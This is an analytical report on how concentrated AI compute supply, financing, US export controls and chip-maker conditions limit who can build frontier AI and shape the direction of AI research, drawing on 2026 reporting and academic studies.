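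Direct supply also gives chip suppliers and lenders a larger role. In October, four financial firms agreed to fund a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease it to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and what the equipment sells for. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. The lease lets Anthropic get chips without going through a cloud provider, but it depends on Broadcom's credit.

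OpenAI is taking a similar approach. It has rented capacity from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, and reportedly plans to buy Google's TPUs outright. Reports of the purchase rely on unnamed sources, and TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips* (2026) adds that the price, quantity and delivery dates are undisclosed.

In June OpenAI also unveiled Jalapeño, an inference chip it designed with Broadcom (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*). The company wants the chip in use before the end of 2026 and plans 10 gigawatts of custom chips with Broadcom by 2029. In Outlook Business's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips*, Bikash Barai, co-founder of the security company FireCompass, called building a chip and having enough capacity "two very different problems". Its own chip would make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but the company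 would still have to compete for the same scarce memory and packaging, and an inference chip does little for training.

### Neocloud contracts that may fail

Neoclouds are Anthropic's most attractive alternative to Google and Amazon because they don't develop competing models, but they are also the least certain to deliver. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of the $41.3 billion Lambda commitment ends if Lambda does not secure the lease on its site. Together, these conditions affect nearly $80 billion of capacity.

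Lenders have become much more cautious since the summer. AI companies and their suppliers issued $113 billion of debt in June and $23 billion in September, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of at least 18 data-centre financings with yields of 10% or more. One hedge fund turned down a deal because the tenant could leave if the project ran more than three months late. Such a clause protects an AI developer against delay but makes the data centre harder to finance.

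Nscale's debt rose from $137 million in June to $5.5 billion in September, and the company needs more cash, according to *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026). Waters, who writes a personal newsletter, also points out that Nvidia's promises to neoclouds now take effect only if the neoclouds secure financing. A bank can still rely on a promise that begins when its loan closes, so this condition weakens Nvidia's support less than it might seem.

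Martina Raveni of the research firm GlobalData says in IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) that "a large revenue backlog is not cash." Nscale and Lambda are preparing to sell shares to the public. Raveni expects them to find it easier to raise money if the sales go well, and more neoclouds to merge if they do not.

The neoclouds' troubles are connected because separate projects can depend on payments from the same few companies. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su found this by mapping the industry's financing contracts in a November working paper. When they removed the payment spillovers among key firms from their stress scenario, modelled private losses fell by about 30%, according to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*. The model doesn't estimate how likely the scenario is. But if lenders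 withdraw from neoclouds generally, Anthropic could lose several suppliers at once, and most of those remaining would be its competitors.

### Is money the real limit?

Another explanation of who builds frontier AI is that developers are limited by capital rather than by suppliers. If so, anyone with enough money could order chips, lease a site and hire engineers, and investors would decide who reaches the frontier.

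Anthropic's recent history suggests that the largest developers cannot easily get round the suppliers. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, but customers were asking for more than its chips could serve. It told investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Anthropic had a reason to stress the shortage, since it was selling shares to pay for compute. But in the third quarter it also paid a premium for $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it would not have done if it could easily have got cheaper capacity.

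Money may still become the limit later. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments and owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The total it owes rises to about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Its cash and investments, plus the $84.6 billion it expected from selling shares, would cover less than half of that, and the rest has to come from customers or new investors.

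A newcomer's first obstacle is financing. Epoch AI explains that lenders have little evidence of how a young company would cope with changes in technology or competition, so they charge more or refuse to lend. Broadcom and Google can help such companies borrow by promising to absorb some of the losses.

Capital is hard to treat as a rival explanation because suppliers provide some of it, usually to pay for their own products. Broadcom, Google and Amazon may together finance up to $77 billion for Anthropic. This includes up to $42 billion of notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom to cover lease payments, at 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic says that money from selling shares could give it more freedom to choose its equipment. A developer that can't raise money that way has to accept finance from whichever supplier offers it, along with that supplier's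 chips.

### Would a glut end the suppliers' power?

Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, compares GPUs to airlines. Both cost little to run once they are paid for, so when there is too much capacity "pricing goes into freefall", he told Bloomberg. In a glut, a cloud provider would gain little by refusing to rent to a rival, because the rival could rent elsewhere and keep its customers.

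GPU rents fell in November 2026. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis note cited in Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. The Information, as cited in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, reported that an executive at a company that runs AI models for others said multi-year rents for some advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% within weeks. It also reported that 59% of participants at a trading event for GPU contracts were trying to sell and 23% to buy. The NOWnews article adds that on-demand rents for one Blackwell chip fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

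The price cuts may not reach frontier developers. Analysts at New Street Research think SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to those that Anthropic and Google already paid, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). Musk says that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer are getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He is selling the clusters, so his claim is weak evidence on its own, but it is plausible because small clusters are little use for frontier training.

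Rents have fallen before without ending the shortage. Spot rents for the H100 fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025 (Feeley, 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*), then rose again in 2026. The fall was partly due to the chip's age, and the largest developers were still looking for more capacity during those two years.

A long glut would probably weaken the suppliers at first and strengthen some of them later. Neoclouds with expensive debt would fail or be sold, and Feeley expects the buyers to be companies with strong credit and their own power supply. Fewer companies would then control the supply when demand recovered. Developers with take-or-pay contracts would gain little from lower rents. In the September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic described about 80% of its commitments as non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the capacity.

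### Large developers, newcomers and small groups

Anthropic and OpenAI can get round any single supplier by paying a premium, running their work on several kinds of chip and signing new contracts within months. A dispute with one cloud provider would probably cost them money and perhaps delay a model, but it would not stop them developing frontier AI. They cannot get round the companies that make memory and packaging for nearly every AI chip. Their bargaining position would also be much worse if the neoclouds failed and their remaining suppliers were mostly competitors.

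The four premises fit well-funded newcomers best. According to CafeF, SpaceX would earn about $2.2 billion a year from the 50,000 H200s it was offering in November. A newcomer that rented them all would have about 3% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. To get much more, it would need large clusters and long contracts, and it would have neither Anthropic's software for moving between chips nor the credit to borrow without a supplier's guarantee. Two or three suppliers could stop it by refusing to supply it. xAI built its own clusters from almost nothing, but it had Elon Musk's money and access to Nvidia's chips.

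Small companies and academic groups aren't trying to train the best model in the world, so premise 1 hardly applies to them. They gain most from falling training costs and lower rents on small clusters. Open-weight models also let them work with systems they could never afford to train. That access depends on whether companies such as DeepSeek keep publishing their models. If those companies stopped, cheaper rents would not make up for the loss, because a group that can afford 100 GPUs for a month can't train a replacement.

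## How governments restrict access through chip and cloud companies

A developer refused by one supplier can usually try another, unless a government forbids every supplier to sell to it. The United States has restricted Chinese companies in this way since October 2022, through rules that Nvidia, server makers and data-centre operators must apply to their own customers.

A refusal ordered by a government may look the same to the customer as a commercial one, but the company can't reverse it on its own. Meta decided against renting chips to Anthropic "for now" and could reverse that decision at any time, but Nvidia can't lawfully ship its Blackwell chips to China, whatever a customer there offers. A rough test is whether the company would sell if the rule disappeared. Nvidia almost certainly would, since Jensen Huang lobbied for months for permission to sell more advanced chips to China.

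The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in 2019 how states get this kind of power. As Akimitsu summarises their account, a state with legal authority over the central points of an economic network can deny adversaries access to them (the "chokepoint effect") and collect information about what passes through them (the "panopticon effect").

A single government can cut a buyer off from leading AI chips only because supply is concentrated in a few companies and countries. American companies design most of these chips. The factories are mainly in Taiwan, but under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

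### US export rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides on licences. It says the rules are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. The October 2022 controls therefore covered chips, the computers that contain them and manufacturing equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The table shows how the rules on chips have changed.

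| Rules | Who may buy what | Who must check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls of October 2022, extended in October 2023 | Advanced chips for China need a licence, which BIS normally refused. Since 2023, so do chips sent elsewhere "for an entity" based in China or Macau | The exporter |
| Diffusion rule of January 2025, never enforced | Large orders would have needed a licence worldwide, on terms that depended on the country | The exporter; BIS could also approve data-centre operators in advance |
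| H200 terms of January 2026 | Approved Chinese companies may buy H200s and similar chips, up to half the number sold to US customers for domestic use | BIS, case by case; the buyer, by screening; an independent tester in the US |
| Remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 | Chips need a licence if they are for a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. Six more countries also need licences, with exceptions | The chip seller and the data-centre operator |

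The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which also covered the parameters of some AI models, in its last days in office. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally remove the rule until November 2026, and in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

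The H200 terms followed a decision by President Trump in December 2025. Chips bound for China had to pass through the United States, where they faced a 25% tariff, and the sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped, according to licensing records reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Chinese companies owned the equivalent of a little over a million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so the approved chips would have nearly doubled that total.

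Most of the H200 chips that the US approved for sale to China never arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without giving a reason. Chinese companies therefore needed approval from both the US and China to import H200s, and China was stricter.

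### Renting chips that can't be imported

Export law was written for goods, software and technical knowledge that cross a border. A company that rents compute receives only the results of its calculations, while the chip stays where it is. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. A Chinese company could therefore rent time in Malaysia on a Blackwell chip that it could not import.

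Companies built data centres to meet this demand. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). JPMorgan found that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore rose from 8% to 22% after the controls began, as NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports. A billing address doesn't show where chips end up or who uses them, so these figures don't measure how much capacity Chinese companies rented.

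The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate remote use of restricted chips much as it regulates exports. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). The Senate has not passed it, and the bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

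The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without waiting for the Senate. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Operators that already provide more than that amount to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

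The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

The threshold is low for a serious developer. Training DeepSeek's V3 would have taken 758 H100s about five months, and OpenAI had roughly 2,300 times as much compute as those chips provide at the end of 2025. A Chinese company could still do a lot of research below the threshold, but it couldn't come near the frontier without licences.

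The rule exempts compute used only for recommending products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement. This exemption matters to companies such as ByteDance, whose TikTok service depends on recommendation. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported.

Lawyers doubt that BIS had the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS now also says that the 2023 rule already applied where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it asks companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Many had probably relied on BIS's earlier advice.

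Congress may settle the question through the AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions on remote access. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The act would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, but in the draft that Lau and colleagues describe it is permanent.

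### Nvidia's 51% condition

On 3 November, nearly two weeks before BIS released its rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The newspaper cited five unnamed people, who said Nvidia's sales staff gave the instructions verbally and only for new contracts (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. CNBC, also citing unnamed sources, later reported that Nvidia would not sell to customers who rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies (Mint, *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*).

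No published rule imposed that limit on 3 November. Two weeks later, BIS announced a reading of the 2023 rule that is close to that limit. However, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the reading as referring to a single company that uses more than half of the compute, whereas Nvidia's reported condition counts all Chinese tenants together. The table applies the three tests to illustrative data centres outside the United States.

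| H100s in the data centre | Rented to Chinese companies | Nvidia's condition | BIS's reading of the 2023 rule | November 2026 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 4,000, to one company | Met | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| 10,000 | 6,000, to three companies equally | Broken | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| 1,000 | 600, to one company | Broken | Licence needed | Below the threshold |

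Above about 1,550 H100s, a provider now reaches the government's threshold before Nvidia's limit. BIS can still license amounts above the threshold, but Nvidia could refuse to sell even to a provider with a licence.

Nvidia's condition privately enforces a restriction that was not yet law in that form. A sales team can impose it in days, while a bill may wait months for a vote. But a Chinese company that loses its capacity this way has no legal text to consult and no agency to appeal to, and a cloud provider can't check whether Nvidia treats competing providers the same way.

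Nvidia had its own reasons to act early. It had warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose them and Nvidia to legal action, which made a data centre full of Chinese tenants a potential liability. Refusing such buyers also costs Nvidia little during a shortage. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Colette Kress replied that total revenue would not be affected because of the backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

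It is unclear whether officials asked Nvidia to impose the limit. The new rule also lets BIS tell an individual company that particular sales need a licence, so some future refusals that look like commercial decisions may come from the government.

Governments can also gather information through companies. Sellers must now obtain evidence of how a foreign data centre screens its customers. If the operator won't provide it, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use software that can report the location of its chips for government audits. Its industry group had previously called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The Chip Security Act, another of the bills attached to the defence package, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring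 for advanced chips sent abroad.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would allow cloud providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). American officials would then learn about foreign companies' AI work from those companies' cloud providers.

### Priority for domestic buyers

Another kind of rule would give domestic customers priority. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would have let American companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the defence bill in 2025. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill.

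The H200 terms already give American buyers a weaker form of priority, because exports may not reduce the capacity available to them or exceed half of domestic sales. How much a stronger version would help depends on who gets the chips. The 880,000 approved chips would matter a great deal to one developer, since they equalled about half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but they were only about 4% of the AI compute that chip makers had sold worldwide by then.

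Giving American buyers priority doesn't determine which of them get the chips. A startup that can't find a short-term contract would gain little if the hyperscalers bought the extra chips. A priority rule meant to widen access would need to reserve some chips for small customers, which neither the GAIN AI Act, as reported, nor the H200 terms do.

### Countries with neither chips nor large clouds

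Most governments can't use either of the effects Farrell and Newman describe to control access to AI chips, because they have no chip designer or hyperscaler to regulate. Other governments set the rules that limit their companies' access.

The November rule gives American companies an advantage in some of these countries. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt, provided the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A local neocloud in Jakarta must therefore wait for a licence that an American hyperscaler in the same city doesn't need. Firmus, Nvidia's partner in Indonesia, also needs a licence unless it has an American parent. In the sixth country, the United Arab Emirates, only companies approved in advance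 are exempt.

The Commerce Department has also threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia may have had its own reasons for the rule, but it would give Washington some of the information it wants.

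Governments can also cut off access to finished models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only a few states can realistically train frontier models. They advise the others to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control and keep open-weight models as a fallback.

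Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a government that falls back on them avoids American licensing but depends on Chinese companies. Beijing could stop those companies from publishing new models. Models already downloaded would keep working, so the dependence is mainly on future versions.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

Chinese companies behave as if the controls hurt them. In November, some tried to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before the rules tightened, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*). Lau has an interest in looser rules, but companies would not hurry to rent foreign capacity if domestic chips were just as good.

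Model performance is harder to interpret. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of the few that government testers have compared directly with American models. British and American testers ran it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5, Woodward and Rogoyski report. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. The test also can't show how much of the gap comes from a shortage of compute and how much from differences in data or skill.

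Some Chinese developers probably trained their models on restricted chips, which weakens the common argument that strong Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, prove the controls failed. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. American officials have also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. If developers did use restricted chips, the models show that the controls leaked, but they are weak evidence of what Chinese developers could do with domestic chips alone. The numerical patterns can suggest which chip trained a model but not where the chip was, so they can't show whether developers smuggled chips or rented them abroad. BIS had not clearly forbidden renting abroad.

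Smuggling has probably been large as well. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over servers that allegedly passed through a Southeast Asian company, which bought about $2.5 billion worth. The defendants have not been convicted. At the top of Epoch AI's range of estimates, smuggled chips would outnumber those in China's official count, so that count may be far too low to judge the controls by.

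The controls have probably made compute scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, with rented and smuggled chips replacing part of the lost supply. Nobody knows how many months this has delayed them, because it is impossible to observe how China's AI industry would have developed without the controls.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Huang's main argument against the controls is that they help Nvidia's Chinese competitors. If Chinese buyers can't get American chips, he argues, they will buy domestic ones, and the makers will use the income to improve them. Eventually China would no longer need American chips, and the United States would lose both its sales and its leverage. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, made a related argument for the H200 terms in January, saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

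Beijing's behaviour partly supports this. It banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in late 2025 to help domestic suppliers, and it held back H200 imports in 2026 even though Washington had approved them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused to accept H200s before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

The same facts also weaken Huang's argument. If Beijing blocks American chips even when it can have them, selling more of them won't stop China from developing its own. Supporters of the controls can argue that China chose self-sufficiency long ago. Huang's side can answer that Beijing learned from the 2022 controls that Washington might cut off supplies again, so a licence that could be withdrawn the next year was never going to change its plans. That answer seems partly right, but it implies that relaxing the rules now would not easily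 undo the damage.

Controls on chips raise demand for Chinese substitutes, but the 2022 controls also restrict the manufacturing equipment Chinese factories need to make them. The net effect therefore depends heavily on how tight the equipment controls are. They still allow substantial sales to China, where the equipment maker ASML expects to earn about 20% of its 2026 revenue. The Match Act, the third bill attached to the defence package, would tighten them, though Eastland reports that its ban on servicing machines already in Chinese factories was softened into a requirement for American permission.

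## How concentrated compute affects the direction of AI research

A shortage of compute can slow researchers down and change what they work on. Economists call the speed of progress the rate of innovation, and the choice of problems and methods its direction. Two countries could make equally fast progress in AI while one worked on ever larger language models and the other on small models that run on a phone.

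### Why companies may choose the wrong direction

Much of the theory comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In his work on directed technical change, companies favour improving technologies with large markets or expensive products, because those improvements earn more.

Directing research toward large markets is often good for everyone, since a large market usually means that many people want something. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) models two ways this can go wrong. Companies may earn a higher markup on one technology than on another that is just as useful. A technology may also help or harm people who aren't paying for it, and companies have little reason to consider those effects. Acemoglu estimated that such distortions could be substantial in industrial automation, health care and energy. He calls the evidence suggestive, and his cases did not include AI compute. He argues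 that companies and scientists are best placed to experiment with new methods, but that systematic pressures can still push them in the wrong direction.

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that the AI industry's incentives favour automating jobs over helping workers do them, according to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026). This would be a problem even if thousands of companies owned equal shares of the world's chips, but concentration makes it worse if the few companies that can afford large projects all want to sell the same kind of product.

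A company also gains little from continuing to develop an unfashionable method. If the method becomes useful in ten years, other firms will probably have replaced the company's version and will earn most of the profit.

### How the price of compute changes the choice of project

Suppose a laboratory can do only one of two projects. Project A is worth 100 units and needs 1,000 GPU-months, while Project B is worth 60 units and needs 100 GPU-months. Each has other costs of 20 units. These numbers are illustrative, and a unit could stand for $50,000.

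| Price of a GPU-month | Project A | Project B | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 (about $2 an hour) | 100 − 30 − 20 = 50 | 60 − 3 − 20 = 37 | A |
| 0.08 (about $5.50 an hour) | 100 − 80 − 20 = 0 | 60 − 8 − 20 = 32 | B |

The choice switches at a GPU price of about 0.044, or $3 an hour. Two laboratories with the same ideas and equally good researchers would therefore do different research if one paid $2 an hour and the other paid $5.50.

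Suppose project B would also bring benefits worth 20 to people who don't pay for it, such as patients whose hospital could run a small model on its own computers. At the lower price, B would be worth 57 to society and A 50, but the laboratory would still choose A. This is the kind of distortion Acemoglu describes, and cheap compute causes it here, because at the higher price of 0.08 the laboratory would have chosen B anyway.

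A company that owns chips has cheap compute only if something keeps the chips off the rental market, such as a contract that forbids resale or custom hardware that few outsiders can use. Otherwise, using the chips for research means giving up the 0.08 it could earn by renting them out, so it should choose B too. The company may also choose A because A is worth more to it than to anyone else. For example, a better chatbot is worth more to a company with a hundred million users.

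For many researchers the price hardly matters, because they have a fixed number of chips and no budget to rent more. A university group with four GPUs would need 21 years for project A and just over two years for project B.

### Methods that suit the available chips

A research idea can also fail because the available chips run it badly. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

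A method that consists mostly of multiplications a GPU can do at the same time keeps the whole chip busy, so researchers can run large experiments on a modest budget. A method that needs many small steps in sequence leaves most of the chip idle, so its experiments are smaller, its results look worse, and chip designers have little reason to support it. Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" uses examples from early computer science to argue that this mismatch can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. Hooker expects the problem to grow as chips become more specialised.

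The transformer, the design behind most current language models, may be benefiting from a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware. According to *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), chip makers optimise for transformers, while text diffusion, which produces a whole passage at once and refines it in several passes, lacks efficient hardware. Nobody knows whether text diffusion would turn out better in the long run. The paper also acknowledges that the hardware lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on what already works, as happened when GPUs made neural networks practical for recognising images.

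The hardware lottery depends on how chips work, so a thousand small owners of H100s would have the same incentive to use transformers as a few large ones. Concentration matters more for the next generation of chips, which researchers can influence. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for expected chips before they go on sale, partly to create a market for them. Researchers at Google, which designs its own TPUs, are much better placed to do this than those at a university. Long contracts can also fix the choice of hardware for years, as at OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio.

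### Rationing inside Google

A researcher at a company with millions of chips still has to compete with colleagues for them, as Noam Shazeer did at Google before he left for OpenAI. According to the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished, Google's researchers are "fiercely divided" over which projects deserve compute, and co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation process to move compute to projects he thinks are important. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and is now its chairman, has complained that long-term research gets too little compute.

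The claims about Brin and Hassabis come from unnamed people, and the head of a laboratory would probably want more compute for his own priorities anyway. But long-term research clearly loses out when chips are scarce, because serving customers is so profitable. By earlier estimates, the chips serving Anthropic's customers earned around $14 of revenue per GPU-hour in the first half of 2026. Even at half that, using a chip for research would cost 0.10 per GPU-month in the worked example, and project A would lose money. Company researchers may therefore face a higher effective price than academics who rent chips on the open market.

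Concentration can narrow research even when a company has plenty of compute. If ten laboratories each had a tenth of Google's chips, researchers whose project was rejected by one could take it to the other nine. At Google, a few people can decide for everyone. They may be good judges, and a founder with time and money can back ideas that a committee would reject, but their mistakes could affect a large part of the field at once.

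### What universities still work on

Researchers have been measuring the compute divide, the gap between large AI companies and everyone else, since about 2020. That year, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed published an analysis of 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences. They found that large companies and elite universities had increased their share of papers at the main AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012, while lower-ranked universities had lost ground. Also in 2020, Joel Klinger and two colleagues found that the variety of topics in AI preprints had stopped growing, and that research involving companies covered a narrower range than academic research. Company researchers did more deep learning and less work on health applications or the social effects of AI.

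In 2023, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic-only teams had become rarer in fields that need a lot of compute, especially research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Academics were increasingly building on open models that companies had trained.

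These studies describe the trend well, but they can't show what caused it. Deep learning, the cost of compute and company spending on AI all grew over the same years, and any of them could have caused it.

The gap between industry and academia has not closed. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). In a 2024 survey by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues, a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The survey had only around 50 respondents, but a larger study had a similar result. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 foundation model papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and found that the median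 paper used four GPUs.

Universities are still active in AI research. In one study, academics were the senior authors of 4,851 papers and company researchers of 1,425. But only 13.3% of the papers dealt with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous general dataset. About 36% adapted existing models, and 49% studied how finished models behave or how to run them. Only pre-training papers reported using significantly more GPUs than papers on other stages. Researchers most often used Meta's open-weight Llama models.

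The four-GPU figure is probably somewhat low, because few papers report their hardware. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with survey answers from the researchers who wrote them, and found that 46% of the researchers had used more GPUs than their papers stated and 15% had used fewer.

#### Do more GPUs lead to more influential papers?

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, studied 13,921 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they measured computing capability by multiplying the number of GPUs by the speed of each one. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most capability accounted for 84% to 90% of the total but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, year and conference, they found that ten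 times as much capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile.

This is good evidence that researchers with few GPUs can still write influential papers, at least in language technology. It is much weaker evidence that compute doesn't affect the direction of research. The data cover only published papers, so they leave out projects that researchers never started because they had no chips. Most papers used little compute by industry standards. The median configuration in 2025 was about as fast as four A100s, the GPUs that preceded the H100, so the study mostly compares small users with slightly larger ones. Only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, which may also have affected the result.

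### What happens when researchers get more compute

Good researchers attract both chips and citations, so comparing researchers who have many chips with those who have few is a poor way to measure the effect of compute. A better test uses a change in access that is unrelated to the researcher's ability. Two recent studies do this, though neither is about AI companies.

#### American supercomputers, 2015–2022

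Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied XSEDE, a programme that gave American researchers time on public supercomputers. A committee judged how much compute each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so the programme used a formula to cut the committee's recommendations. The size of the cut depended mostly on how busy the machines were that quarter and on how much of the project's money came from the National Science Foundation, which the study controlled for. Similar projects could therefore get different shares of their recommended compute by luck.

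Across 711 grants, an increase of ten percentage points in that share led to about 15% more papers, or roughly one extra paper for an average grant. The topics also became about 5% less common among other researchers on average, mainly because of each grant's most unusual papers. Researchers with more compute also tried subjects that were new to them. Journal quality did not change measurably, but each grant's least-cited paper got fewer citations, perhaps because fewer people worked on its topic.

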